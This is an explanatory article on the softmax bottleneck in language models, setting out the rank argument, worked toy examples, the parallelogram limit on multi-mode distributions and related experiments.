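# The softmax bottleneck in language models and whether copying from the context removes it

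## How a language model turns its context into next-token probabilities

The softmax bottleneck is a limit on the predictions that a language model can make. A language model is a program that takes some text, its context, and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots write by repeatedly choosing a next piece according to these probabilities and adding it to the context. Most language models compute the probabilities for a hundred thousand or more candidates from one list of a few thousand numbers. Yang and colleagues showed in 2018 that, because of this mismatch, a model cannot produce some sets of probabilities, however long it is trained. Later researchers argued that a model can get around the limit by copying words directly from its context. Their argument concerns the last step of the computation, which produces the probabilities.

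### Tokens and the vocabulary

The pieces of text, called tokens, may be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. In one user's test, the tokenizer that Moonshot AI publishes with its model Kimi K3 turned a string of ten letters and symbols into the six numbers 27, 91, 348, 11129, 91 and 29. The number 91 appears twice because the string contains two vertical bars.

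The vocabulary is the full set of tokens that a model can output, and V is the number of tokens in it. Developers choose V before training. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off, because a larger vocabulary packs the same text into fewer tokens but requires larger tables to hold a vector for each token. The report considers the overhead of the tables negligible in models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model it presents has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, compared with 32,768 for Mistral Large 2. Vocabularies have tended to grow. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and 202,048 for Llama 4.

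### From hidden state to probabilities

A neural network turns the context into a single vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state, h. Its length, the hidden dimension d, is the same whether the context has five tokens or a hundred thousand. Two contexts with the same h get the same next-token probabilities.

To get from h to probabilities, the model uses a table W with V rows and d columns, the output embedding matrix. Each token has one row, a vector of the same length as h. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its row with h: multiply the first number of one by the first number of the other, do the same for the second numbers and so on, and add up the results. The score is the token's logit. For token v, with row w<sub>v</sub>,

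$$z_v = w_v \cdot h, \qquad p(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

The second formula, the softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all V tokens. The probabilities are therefore all greater than zero and add up to one.

W and the softmax together form the softmax head. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) use the term "LM head" and write D for the hidden dimension. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) calls W the unembedding matrix. W stays the same for every context and only h changes, which is what matters for the bottleneck.

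A toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers can be worked out by hand. In this example, the rows of W are (1, 0) for *tea*, (0, 1) for *coffee* and (−1, 1) for *soup*, and the network turns the context "She brewed a pot of" into the hidden state h = (2, 1).

- *tea*: 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2
- *coffee*: 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1
- *soup*: −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1

Raising e to these powers gives 7.389, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 10.475. Dividing each by the total gives 0.705 for *tea*, 0.259 for *coffee* and 0.035 for *soup*.

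It is often easier to work with the logarithms of the probabilities. (All logarithms here are natural.) In the example they are −0.349, −1.349 and −3.349, and each is the token's logit minus 2.349, the logarithm of the total. Within any one context, log-probabilities and logits differ by a constant, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which the division then cancels. Kadav and colleagues use this to compress models. They subtract the same vector from every row of W, which leaves the predictions unchanged, and look for the version of W that loses least when they round its entries to a few bits.

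In real models V is much larger than d. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open model from July 2026, has a hidden dimension of 7,168 and a vocabulary of 163,840, or about 23 tokens for every number in h. Its W would therefore hold about 1.17 billion entries, roughly 0.04% of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. The ratio is larger in small models. Qwen3.5 4B has a hidden dimension of 2,560 and a vocabulary of 248,320, a ratio of 97 to 1, and by Kadav and colleagues' count its W accounts for about 16% of the model's nominal size. The model multiplies h by the whole of W for every token it generates, so widening h adds computation at every step.

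### Training and perplexity

Training sets the entries of W and the parameters of the network together. The model reads a large body of text, and at each position it gives a probability to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability. In the toy example the loss is 0.349 if the next token was *tea*, 1.349 if it was *coffee* and 3.349 if it was *soup*. Adding up the losses over all positions gives the cross-entropy loss, which Wan, Zhang and Bansal (2023), in *HISTALIGN*, write as

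$$\ell = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid c_t)$$

where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t and c<sub>t</sub> the context before it. For each parameter, the training program works out how the loss would respond to a small change (the gradient) and then nudges the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation runs backwards, from the probabilities through W to h and from there into the network.

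A long context rarely occurs more than once in the training text and is usually followed by only one next token there, so nobody observes the true distribution over next tokens. "The true probabilities" after a context are those of the process that produces the text, and the model has to approximate them by treating similar contexts alike.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Suppose that a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that is 4. A model that always split its probability evenly among four tokens, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all V tokens in the vocabulary would score V. A drop in perplexity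 from 20 to 19 means that the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities rises from 1/20 to 1/19, or by about 5%.

Perplexities from different models are hard to compare. *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation* (Zhong, Lei and Chen, 2022) reports 18.70 for a standard model of 247 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Kadav and colleagues, also using WikiText, measured 10.89 for Qwen3.5 4B and 74.97 for Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Each model has its own tokenizer, so the averages are over different tokens, and the sevenfold gap doesn't show which model is better. The informative comparisons keep the text and the tokenizer fixed and change one part of the model.

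### The rank of a matrix

The softmax bottleneck is a statement about the rank of a matrix, a property that tells how much independent information a table of numbers holds. Take the toy model again, with the first context as A and two more contexts, B with h = (0, 2) and C with h = (2, 2). These are the logits:

| Context | *tea* | *coffee* | *soup* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
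| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Row C equals row A plus half of row B (2 + 0, 1 + 1, −1 + 1 in the three columns). Rows A and B are not multiples of each other, so neither can replace the other. The rank is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, each row that is a combination of the remaining ones, and here it is 2.

Counting independent columns instead of rows always gives the same rank. Here the *soup* column is the *coffee* column minus the *tea* column, which leaves two independent columns. A table's rank therefore cannot exceed its number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, so a three-by-three table has rank at most 3. If the last entry were 1 instead of 0, no row would be a combination of the other two and the rank would be 3. The toy model could not produce that table with any three hidden states, because d limits the rank of its logits to 2.

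### Self-attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which information from earlier tokens reaches the hidden state through self-attention. The network keeps one vector for each position in the context and updates all of them layer by layer. A self-attention layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including the current one, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The layer then averages the values with these weights and adds the result to the current vector. A position whose key matches the query well gets a large weight, however far back it is. Each layer has several sets of the three matrices, called heads, which run in parallel. Pythia-70m,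 a small research model with d = 512, has eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of 64 numbers each. After the last layer, the vector at the final position is h.

### Models that look things up

The models described so far are parametric, meaning that their weights are fixed after training and the context affects the next-token probabilities only through h. Other models also store examples and use them when predicting. Zhong and colleagues describe this memory as a set of pairs, each made up of a context and the token that followed it. The model compares the current context with the stored ones, usually through their hidden states, and raises the probability of the tokens that followed the most similar contexts. Adding an example to the memory changes the predictions immediately, without further training.

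A language model that contains a lookup table still counts as parametric if training sets the table's entries and they stay fixed afterwards. Some models of 2026 contain large tables of this kind, indexed by n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs, puts the tables of one such model, which the Chinese company Meituan released in November 2026, at about 135 billion parameters.

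Zhong and colleagues sort memories by where their pairs come from. Local memory holds pairs from the current context. If the context is "Ana met Ben and Ana", with one token per word, the memory contains "Ana" → *met*, "Ana met" → *Ben*, and so on up to the last token. The state after the second "Ana" resembles the state after the first, so a model that compares the two can propose *met* as the next token. Wan and colleagues use the same kind of memory but represent each pair as a hidden state and a token.

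Long-term memory comes from earlier parts of the same document that no longer fit into the model's input. The computation required by standard self-attention grows with the square of the input's length, and in 2022 Zhong and colleagues gave 100 to 3,000 tokens as the typical length of a segment, so most of a 10,000-token document lay outside it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 successor to Kimi K3, accepts 1,048,576 tokens, so much of what counted as long-term memory in 2022 would now be part of the context. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that each query in 24 of the 93 layers attends to no more than 2,048 selected positions, which is one of the reductions in computation behind such long inputs.

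External memory is a stored corpus, which may be the whole training set or a collection from a specialized field. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it held on the order of 100 million pairs, compared with about 10,000 in long-term memory. Searching that many pairs has to be approximate, and it is still slow. Their standard model processed 3,600 tokens per second, while the same model with an external memory processed 300.

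Self-attention can use what it finds in the context only by passing it through the d numbers of h and then through the fixed table W, whereas a local memory adds its contribution after that point, directly to the probabilities of the tokens it has stored. If this difference is overlooked, local memory looks the least necessary of the three, since self-attention already has access to every token in the context. Researchers had made this objection before Zhong and colleagues took up the idea.

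## Why a fixed embedding matrix limits the set of distributions

Whether a local memory can add anything depends on what the softmax head cannot do with the hidden state h from self-attention. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proved that the head has a limit, using little more than the definition of rank.

### The table that the model has to match

Yang and colleagues describe a language as a set of contexts, each paired with the true distribution P\* over the next token. For N contexts and a vocabulary of V tokens, the log-probability matrix A has N rows and V columns, and its entry in row i, column j is log P\*(x<sub>j</sub> | c<sub>i</sub>). They assume that every true probability is above zero, which keeps the logarithms finite, since a slip or an odd phrasing can put almost any token anywhere. They also assume that N is finite. A real language has no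 limit on the number of contexts, but a head that cannot match some finite set of contexts cannot match a larger set that contains them.

The model produces a table of the same shape. The hidden states for the N contexts form the rows of a matrix H with d columns. The logits for all the contexts are HWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and the entry in row i, column j is h<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>. The model can match the true distributions only if some choice of H and W gives the true probabilities in every row after the softmax.

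### Different logits, same probabilities

HWᵀ can differ from A by a constant in each row, because adding a constant to a row of logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The proof also needs the reverse, that two rows of logits that give the same probabilities can differ only by a constant. The ratio of the probabilities of tokens j and k is exp(z<sub>j</sub> − z<sub>k</sub>), since both have the same denominator. If the rows z and z′ give the same probabilities, then z<sub>j</sub> − z<sub>k</sub> = z′<sub>j</sub> − z′<sub>k</sub> for every pair of tokens. Rearranging gives z′<sub>j</sub> − z<sub>j</sub> = z′<sub>k</sub> − z<sub>k</sub>, so the rows differ by the same amount at every token.

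The true log-probabilities are themselves one valid set of logits, because the exponential turns them back into numbers that already add up to one. So the model is right in every context exactly when

$$HW^\top = A + \lambda \mathbf{1}^\top$$

where λ is a column of N constants, one for each context and free to take any value, and **1**ᵀ is a row of V ones.

Because of the free constants, a model can sometimes match the probabilities of a logit table that it can't produce. In the toy model with *tea*, *coffee* and *soup*, changing the last logit in the table from 0 to 1 gave a table of rank 3, which no hidden states of length 2 can produce. But the changed row, (2, 2, 1), gives the same probabilities as (1, 1, 0), which the toy model produces with h = (1, 1).

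### Why the log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1

Column j of HWᵀ is a sum of the d columns of H, weighted by the d entries of w<sub>j</sub>. All V columns are combinations of the same d columns, so the rank of HWᵀ is at most d, however large N and V are.

To carry this over to A, solve the equation above for one of its rows. Write u<sub>k</sub> for the k-th column of W, laid out as a row of V numbers. If the model is right in every context, row i of A is

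$$a_i = h_{i1}u_1 + h_{i2}u_2 + \dots + h_{id}u_d - \lambda_i \mathbf{1}^\top$$

Every row of A is a linear combination of the same d + 1 rows, u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>d</sub> and the row of ones, and only the coefficients change from one context to the next. The rank of A is therefore at most d + 1. So if d < rank(A) − 1, the model's distribution differs from the true one in at least one context, whatever the network and its parameters. Yang and colleagues call this the softmax bottleneck.

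Although the softmax is nonlinear, the rank of its log-probabilities is at most one higher than the rank of the logits. In *Sigsoftmax*, Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) trace this limit to the exponential. The logarithm undoes it and leaves the logits minus a constant for each context, and these constants add at most one to the rank. In the toy model they add exactly one, since the logits for contexts A, B and C have rank 2 and the log-probabilities have rank 3. Kanai and colleagues note that a bias, a fixed number that some heads add to each token's logit, can add one more.

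### Two distributions that a single number cannot cover

The smallest example of this failure has three tokens and a hidden state of one number. Suppose the true distributions after two contexts, P and Q, are as follows. The last two columns give log-odds relative to *soup*, the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability to that of *soup*.

| Context | *tea* | *coffee* | *soup* | log-odds of *tea* | log-odds of *coffee* |
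|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | −1.504 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −1.504 | 0 |

Log-odds are convenient because the constant in each row cancels. With d = 1, each token's row of W is a single number, and

$$\log\frac{p_{tea}}{p_{soup}} = (w_{tea} - w_{soup})\,h, \qquad \log\frac{p_{coffee}}{p_{soup}} = (w_{coffee} - w_{soup})\,h$$

For any d, the log-odds against a reference token are also a linear function of h. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to compress a model's whole output distribution into d numbers without loss.

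With h = 1, W = (0, −1.504, 0) gives P exactly and W = (−1.504, 0, 0) gives Q. No single W gives both, even if h can vary. In P, the log-odds of *coffee* are not zero, so h is not zero. The log-odds of *tea* are zero in P, so w<sub>tea</sub> must equal w<sub>soup</sub>. The log-odds of *tea* are then zero for every h, but they are −1.504 in Q. On a graph with the two log-odds as its axes, W fixes a line through the origin and h determines the point on it. P lies on one axis and Q on the other, so no such line passes through both.

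This pair slips past the rule d < rank(A) − 1. A has two rows here, its rank is 2, and d = 1 is not below 2 − 1. The exact condition, which Yang and colleagues prove as a separate proposition, is that d must be at least the smallest rank that any choice of λ gives to A + λ**1**ᵀ. (The "at least" half follows from the rank of HWᵀ. For the other half they assume a network flexible enough to give each context whatever h it needs.)

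That smallest rank is the rank of the table of log-odds. Subtracting the *soup* column of any shifted table from all its columns gives the log-odds, and the subtraction cannot raise the rank. The log-odds table, with a column of zeros for *soup*, is also one of the shifted tables. Its rank for P and Q is 2, so d must be 2. The simpler rule, based on rank(A), can miss a failure when d is one too small. It detects the failure if a third context is added in which all three tokens are equally likely, because A then has rank 3, even though the model can match the added context under any W by setting h to zero.

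*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) restates the rule as: a head can match the data if and only if the log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The log-probabilities of P and Q have rank 2, which is d + 1, and the head still can't match them.

### A limit on families of contexts

A softmax head of any dimension d can represent any single distribution. Even with d = 1, W can hold the log-probabilities and h can be set to 1. A head with d dimensions can match the distributions of any d contexts at once if each column of W holds the log-probabilities for one context and each h selects the corresponding column. When there are more than d contexts, they have to share the d columns, so an exact match is not always possible, and a real model uses one W for billions of contexts.

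The limit disappears once d reaches V − 1. At that size, the first V − 1 rows of W can form an identity matrix, and the last row can be all zeros. If h lists the log-odds of each of the first V − 1 tokens against the last, the softmax returns the right probabilities. The same W works for any distribution, so any number of contexts can share it. The smallest failure therefore needs three tokens, because with two tokens d = 1 already equals V − 1.

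*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the same facts geometrically. The distributions over V tokens form a space of V − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities must add up to one. A softmax head reaches only a slice of that space with at most d dimensions. For Kimi K3, that is at most 7,168 of 163,839 dimensions. Training can change the slice by changing W, but once training ends, every context gets a distribution from the same slice.

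### Why a better network leaves the bound in place

The proof puts no condition on H. The network below the output layer affects the result only through the hidden states, and the bound holds even if the network can assign any vector h to each context, as Godey and Artzi assume in their analysis. Adding layers, parameters or training text can bring the hidden states closer to the best ones for a given W, but cannot increase their dimension.

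Yang and colleagues tested a variant that might look like an exception. Their *mixture of contexts* computes several vectors of length d for each context and averages them, with weights that depend on the context, before the softmax. The average is again a vector of length d, so the proof applies unchanged. They put mixture-of-experts layers, in which a learned gate sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, in the same category, because that mixing also takes place before the output. (Mixing several distributions after the softmax is another matter, and they proposed a *mixture of softmaxes* for that reason.)

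Measurements agree with the proof. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with V = 10,000, Yang and colleagues estimated the rank of the log-probabilities at 400 for a standard head with d = 400 and at 280 for a mixture of contexts with d = 280. Finlayson and colleagues used singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to a table. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In Pythia models with d from 512 to 1,024, the singular values dropped almost to zero exactly at position d. They also found low rank in OpenAI's commercial model gpt-3.5-turbo, where the singular values of nearly 6,000 output distributions dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, although OpenAI's vocabularies had over 100,000 tokens.

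### The two easy fixes

Yang and colleagues considered two "easy fixes" before proposing their own. One is to go back to n-gram models, which store how often each token followed each short run of tokens in the training text. Every run has its own row of probabilities, and no shared W constrains the rows, so the table can have any rank. But the table needs N × V numbers, where N has no upper limit, and its predictions are poor after runs that are rare in the training text. The usual remedy for rare runs is to fall back on shorter ones. Local memory keeps such a record only for the current context, which is why later authors hoped it would offer the same freedom with much smaller drawbacks.

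The other fix is to raise d until it is close to V. Yang and colleagues objected that W would need V × V entries and that the model would overfit. In experiments at the time, raising d beyond several hundred did not help. Hidden dimensions have since grown into the thousands, but vocabularies have grown too. The ratio of V to d was 25 in their standard Penn Treebank model and is about 23 in Kimi K3.

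For a model as large as Kimi K3, the main obstacle to setting d = V is the length of h, not the size of W. W would have 26.8 billion entries, only about 1% of the model's parameters, but h would also need V entries. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a transformer's size with a formula in which the parameters in each layer grow with the square of d. By that formula, making every layer 23 times wider would multiply those parameters by more than 500. Lengthening h just before the output by multiplying it by another matrix would not be enough, because the resulting vectors would still lie in a space of 7,168 dimensions.

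### Is natural language high-rank?

The argument so far is algebra, and it limits the model only if the true table A has a rank above d + 1. Yang and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They think the rank could be as high as V, which they estimate to be on the order of 100,000, while typical hidden dimensions at the time were in the hundreds. They give three reasons.

"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" argues that predictions depend so strongly on context that linear combinations of a few basic patterns could hardly produce all the differences. For example, "north" is likely to be followed by "korea" or "korean" in a news article about international politics, and unlikely to be in a textbook on the domestic history of the United States. But variety alone does not imply high rank. Even a head with d = 1 gives a different distribution for every value of h. A low-rank table can also make "korea"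 more likely in one kind of text than in another, if the same shift in the logits applies to many contexts. High rank requires many linearly independent effects of this kind, and the example doesn't show how many there are.

"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" also argues from meaning that A, the matrix of log-probabilities, has high rank. If A had low rank, people could produce every meaning by averaging and negating a few hundred basic ones, and a few hundred seems too few for everyday life, let alone for specialized fields. This argument is somewhat weaker now that the embedding dimension d is several thousand rather than several hundred. It also assumes that directions in A correspond to meanings.

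The last argument in "Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" is experimental. With a comparable number of parameters, the mixture of softmaxes, whose log-probabilities can have a rank far above the embedding dimension d, had lower perplexity than a standard head on several text datasets. As a control, the paper also compared the two on a task where the standard head has no bottleneck. The models predicted single characters in a text containing only letters and spaces, so the vocabulary size V was a few tens while d was in the hundreds or more. Both kinds of model needed 1.49 bits per character on the test text (lower is better). The mixture's advantage disappeared where the theory predicts it should, which is stronger evidence than the intuitions. However, the experiments compare model performance, so they are only indirect evidence about the rank of A, the matrix of true log-probabilities.

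Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be proved directly, because nobody has access to the true distribution. Counts from a large body of text can't replace it, because a context that occurs only once has zeros in all but one column of its row, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The outputs of a trained model can't replace A either, because the model's softmax head limits their rank.

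### Exact equality and close approximation

Another difficulty with the hypothesis is that tiny changes in the probabilities can change the rank. If Q were (0.4501, 0.1000, 0.4499), its log-odds would not be a multiple of those of P, so a head with d = 1 still could not match both contexts. Yet a model that predicted P in both would be off by only 0.0001 on two tokens. Irregularities this small are enough to give a table full rank. If the true probabilities of a language contain any, A almost certainly has a rank close to V, and the hypothesis is true but implies very little about the quality of predictions. The theorem guarantees an error in at least one context but gives no lower bound on its size.

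With the original P and Q the error is larger. One compromise is W = (1, −1, 0), with h = 0.55 after context P and h = −0.55 after Q. For P it gives 0.524 for *tea*, 0.174 for *coffee* and 0.302 for *soup*, and for Q the same numbers with *tea* and *coffee* exchanged. If both contexts are equally common, the average loss rises from 0.949, the least that any model can achieve on these distributions, to 1.005. Perplexity rises from 2.58 to 2.73, or about 6%. In practice, what matters is the difference in loss between the best table the head can produce and the true one. This difference can vary greatly between two languages with the same rank.

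Singular values show how well a table of lower rank can approximate a given one. If they fall off quickly, a few directions account for nearly all of the table. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied tables larger than A. These had a row for each of up to 10,000 pieces of text and columns for the next-token logits after each of up to 10,000 continuations, with only 50 likely tokens kept per continuation to save memory. The softmax head limits the rank of the columns for any one continuation, but not the rank of the whole table.

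They found that the whole table was close to low rank anyway. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i<sup>0.536</sup>. When the exponent is above 0.5, some fixed rank is enough for any desired accuracy, however large the table grows, whereas below 0.5 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table's size. Most of the trained models had exponents slightly above 0.5. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.37 before any training, and its low-rank structure appeared early in training.

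These results are some evidence against the view of language as a table in which thousands of directions all matter equally. They are not decisive, because Golowich and colleagues measured what models had learned from text, not the text's true distribution, and a model trained with a softmax head might miss exactly the directions that the head makes hard to express. An exponent so close to the threshold also means that a great many directions each contribute a little, and a head with a fixed d has to leave these small contributions out.

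## Which next-token distributions are out of reach

Once training has fixed W, there are some next-token distributions that no hidden state h can produce. Which ones depends on how the rows of W, the tokens' output embeddings, are positioned relative to one another.

### The jester's choice

In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, Chang and McCallum (2022) describe a sentence about a jester who is debating whether to bow to the woman or the king first. It breaks off after "the jester decided on the", so the next word should be *woman* or *king*, each with a probability of nearly one half. They illustrate the typical mistake with GPT-2, which gives *king* 0.70, *queen* 0.15, *woman* 0.05 and *man* 0.02, ranking *queen*, which isn't in the sentence, above *woman*.

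The explanation is that the four embeddings tend to form a parallelogram with *king* and *woman* at opposite corners:

$$w_{king} + w_{woman} = w_{man} + w_{queen}$$

Training produces this arrangement because a context that makes *queen* more likely than *king* usually makes *woman* more likely than *man* by a similar factor. The parallelogram builds that regularity into W, and the jester's sentence is an exception to it.

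Taking the dot product of both sides with h shows that the logits of *king* and *woman* add up to the same number as the logits of *man* and *queen*. The constant that separates log-probabilities from logits appears twice on each side, so it cancels. The log-probabilities therefore obey the same equation, and exponentiating gives

$$P(king)\,P(woman) = P(man)\,P(queen)$$

for every h, and so in every context.

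Now suppose that *king* and *woman* both have probability p. Then P(man)P(queen) = p², and two positive numbers whose product is p² add up to at least 2p. The four words together have a probability of at least 4p, which cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/4. At that limit *man* and *queen* also have 1/4 each, and nothing remains for the rest of the vocabulary. The same argument without the assumption of equal probabilities gives

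$$\sqrt{P(king)} + \sqrt{P(woman)} \le 1$$

If *king* has probability 0.70, for example, *woman* can have at most 0.027. When the true probabilities of *king* and *woman* are 1/2 each, the head's best fit gives them 1/4 each, which doubles the perplexity at that position from 2 to 4.

The dimension d does not appear in this derivation, so a longer h does not help as long as the four embeddings form a parallelogram. Neighbouring corners are unaffected. *King* and *queen* can both come close to one half, because *man* and *woman* can then both be close to zero. (Later work on copying proposes to score *king* and *woman* by their occurrences in the sentence, which avoids the fixed embeddings.)

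### Rough parallelograms

GPT-2's probabilities in the illustration do not satisfy the equation. The product for *king* and *woman* is 0.035, and the product for *man* and *queen* is 0.003. Real embeddings form parallelograms only roughly, and the size of the mismatch decides how strict the cap is. Write ε for the vector w<sub>king</sub> + w<sub>woman</sub> − w<sub>man</sub> − w<sub>queen</sub>. The products then differ by a factor of exp(h · ε), and the cap on two equal probabilities becomes

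$$p \le \frac{1}{2\,(1 + e^{-h\cdot\varepsilon/2})}$$

With h · ε = 0 this is 1/4 again. To give *king* and *woman* 0.45 each, the model needs h · ε to be about 4.4. If ε is not exactly zero, a long enough h in the right direction can reach any such value. But h also sets the logits of all other tokens, and Chang and McCallum point out that very long hidden states make the gradients too large for stable training.

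They prove a version of their result for this case. In their example, ε has length at most 0.01 and h has length at most 20, so h · ε is at most 0.2. No such h can give *king* and *woman* logits of 0.3 or more while keeping *man* and *queen* below 0.2. By the formula above, the cap on equal probabilities rises only to 0.262.

Those lengths are hypothetical. Chang and McCallum measured how close the real embeddings of sets of words were to linear dependence in three GPT models and two of Google's T5 language models. Sets of analogous words and sets of similar words were closer to dependence than random sets of the same size. Larger models were not consistently further from dependence than smaller ones. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was further from it than GPT-2 Small on analogous words but closer on similar words.

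### Distributions with several peaks

The parallelogram is a special case of a theorem about *multi-mode* distributions, in which the likely words lie apart from one another in the embedding space with unlikely words between them. The theorem applies to any set of tokens whose embeddings are nonzero, linearly dependent (some weighted sum of them is zero, with weights that are not all zero), and all on one side of a plane through the origin (a hyperplane, in many dimensions). Every such set contains a group of tokens whose logits cannot all be positive and higher than every other logit in the set.

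To prove it, move the terms with negative weights to the other side of the equation, so that all weights are positive. Neither side is empty, because embeddings on one side of a plane through the origin can't add up to zero if all their weights have the same sign. Let G be the group on the side with the larger total weight and S the group on the other side. If every logit in G were at least some positive number τ and every logit in S were below τ, the dot product of h with the G side would be at least τ times G's total weight, and its dot product with the S side would be less than τ times S's total weight, which is no larger than G's. This is impossible because the two sides are equal.

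The condition that the logits are positive can't always be dropped. If d = 1 and two tokens have embeddings 1 and 2, the first token can't have the higher logit when its logit is positive. But when h = −1, the logits are −1 and −2, so the first token has the higher one. Chang and McCallum think that models rarely give negative logits to their top words. If the embeddings form a parallelogram, the condition isn't needed, because the weights on the two sides of the linear dependence have the same total and the proof works for any τ.

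The theorem's practical effect depends on the size of the dependent sets. In Kimi K3, any 7,169 embeddings are linearly dependent because d is 7,168, but a group of thousands of tokens that can't outrank thousands of others is unlikely to matter in any real sentence. A dependence among four words is more serious, since two of them may well be the only sensible continuations. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) gives theoretical bounds on how accurately a head can set the probabilities of the likeliest tokens.

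### The Ambiguous Template task

Chang and McCallum built a test from the Google analogy dataset, a collection of word quadruples such as *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*. They inserted two words from a quadruple into hand-written sentences where either could come next. One sentence mentions visits to Paris and Germany and ends "I love one of the places more, which is". The two words are either a diagonal of the parallelogram (*Paris* and *Germany*, with *France* and *Berlin* at the other corners) or an edge (*Paris* and *France*). The edge pairs are a control, since the parallelogram doesn't limit their probabilities.

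They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 122,000 such contexts with W frozen and tested it on word pairs that did not occur in training. The table gives the test perplexity for a standard head and for a mixture of three softmaxes, which can place a separate vector near each word.

| Word group | Standard, diagonal | Mixture, diagonal | Standard, edge | Mixture, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3.30 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
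| Capitals of the world | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| Cities in US states | 2.25 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| Family and gender words | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

Some perplexities fall below 2 because many names consist of several tokens, and the later tokens are easy to guess. For place names, the mixture helps much more on diagonals than on edges, as the theorem predicts. For the group that contains the jester's words, it helps only a little, and about equally on both, so the evidence is weakest for the best-known example.

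The individual predictions also suggest that the parallelogram is only part of the problem. For the sentence about Paris and Germany, the standard head gave *Paris* 0.893, *France* 0.045 and *Germany* 0.033. With *Paris* at 0.893, an exact parallelogram would allow *Germany* at most 0.003, so the embeddings were less restrictive than that. Chang and McCallum also found that the standard head's validation perplexity rose quickly with further training, a sign that it was memorizing the training pairs. The task therefore measures both what a head can represent and how well it learns to split probability between two unfamiliar words. In a similar test on noun pairs with no analogy relation, such as *banana* and *lemon*, the mixture was again better, though by smaller margins (1.81 against 1.97 for dissimilar nouns).

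The regularity that causes the problem in the jester example is useful in other contexts. Chang and McCallum wrote contexts that depend on it, such as one that says Miami is not in Wisconsin and asks where it is. On these contexts, the standard head reached a perplexity of 2.50 and the mixture 2.59. Wan and colleagues later used the Ambiguous Template task to test a copy mechanism.

### Tokens that can never rank first

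Another restriction is that a token can never be the most probable one if its embedding lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' embeddings, as Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability*. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board.

The toy model with *tea* at (1, 0), *coffee* at (0, 1) and *soup* at (−1, 1) shows why. Suppose a fourth token, *cocoa*, is at the centre of their triangle, (0, 2/3). Its embedding is the average of the other three, so its logit is always the average of theirs and can't exceed the largest of them. For h = (2, 1), the other logits are 2, 1 and −1, and *cocoa* gets 0.667. Its probability is always the geometric mean of the other three probabilities, so it can't exceed 1/4, which it reaches only when all four are equal. The model would therefore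 predict poorly even when a sentence obviously ends in *cocoa*. Any point inside a hull is a weighted average of the corners, so the same argument applies to larger vocabularies.

Rare words are the most likely to have embeddings inside the hull, because training tends to make their embeddings short. Demeter and colleagues use the phrase "the United States of America" as an example. If *America* is a relatively infrequent word whose embedding lies inside the hull, the model can't give it a high probability, even though almost no other word could follow "the United States of".

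Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small recurrent networks trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate search that found 68% of the interior words in a ten-dimensional check, with almost no false alarms. In an AWD-LSTM model, the search marked 6,155 words as interior at d = 50 and 2,064 at d = 200. These counts are rough because they set the search's main parameter separately for each model, choosing the lowest value that marked at least 1,000 words.

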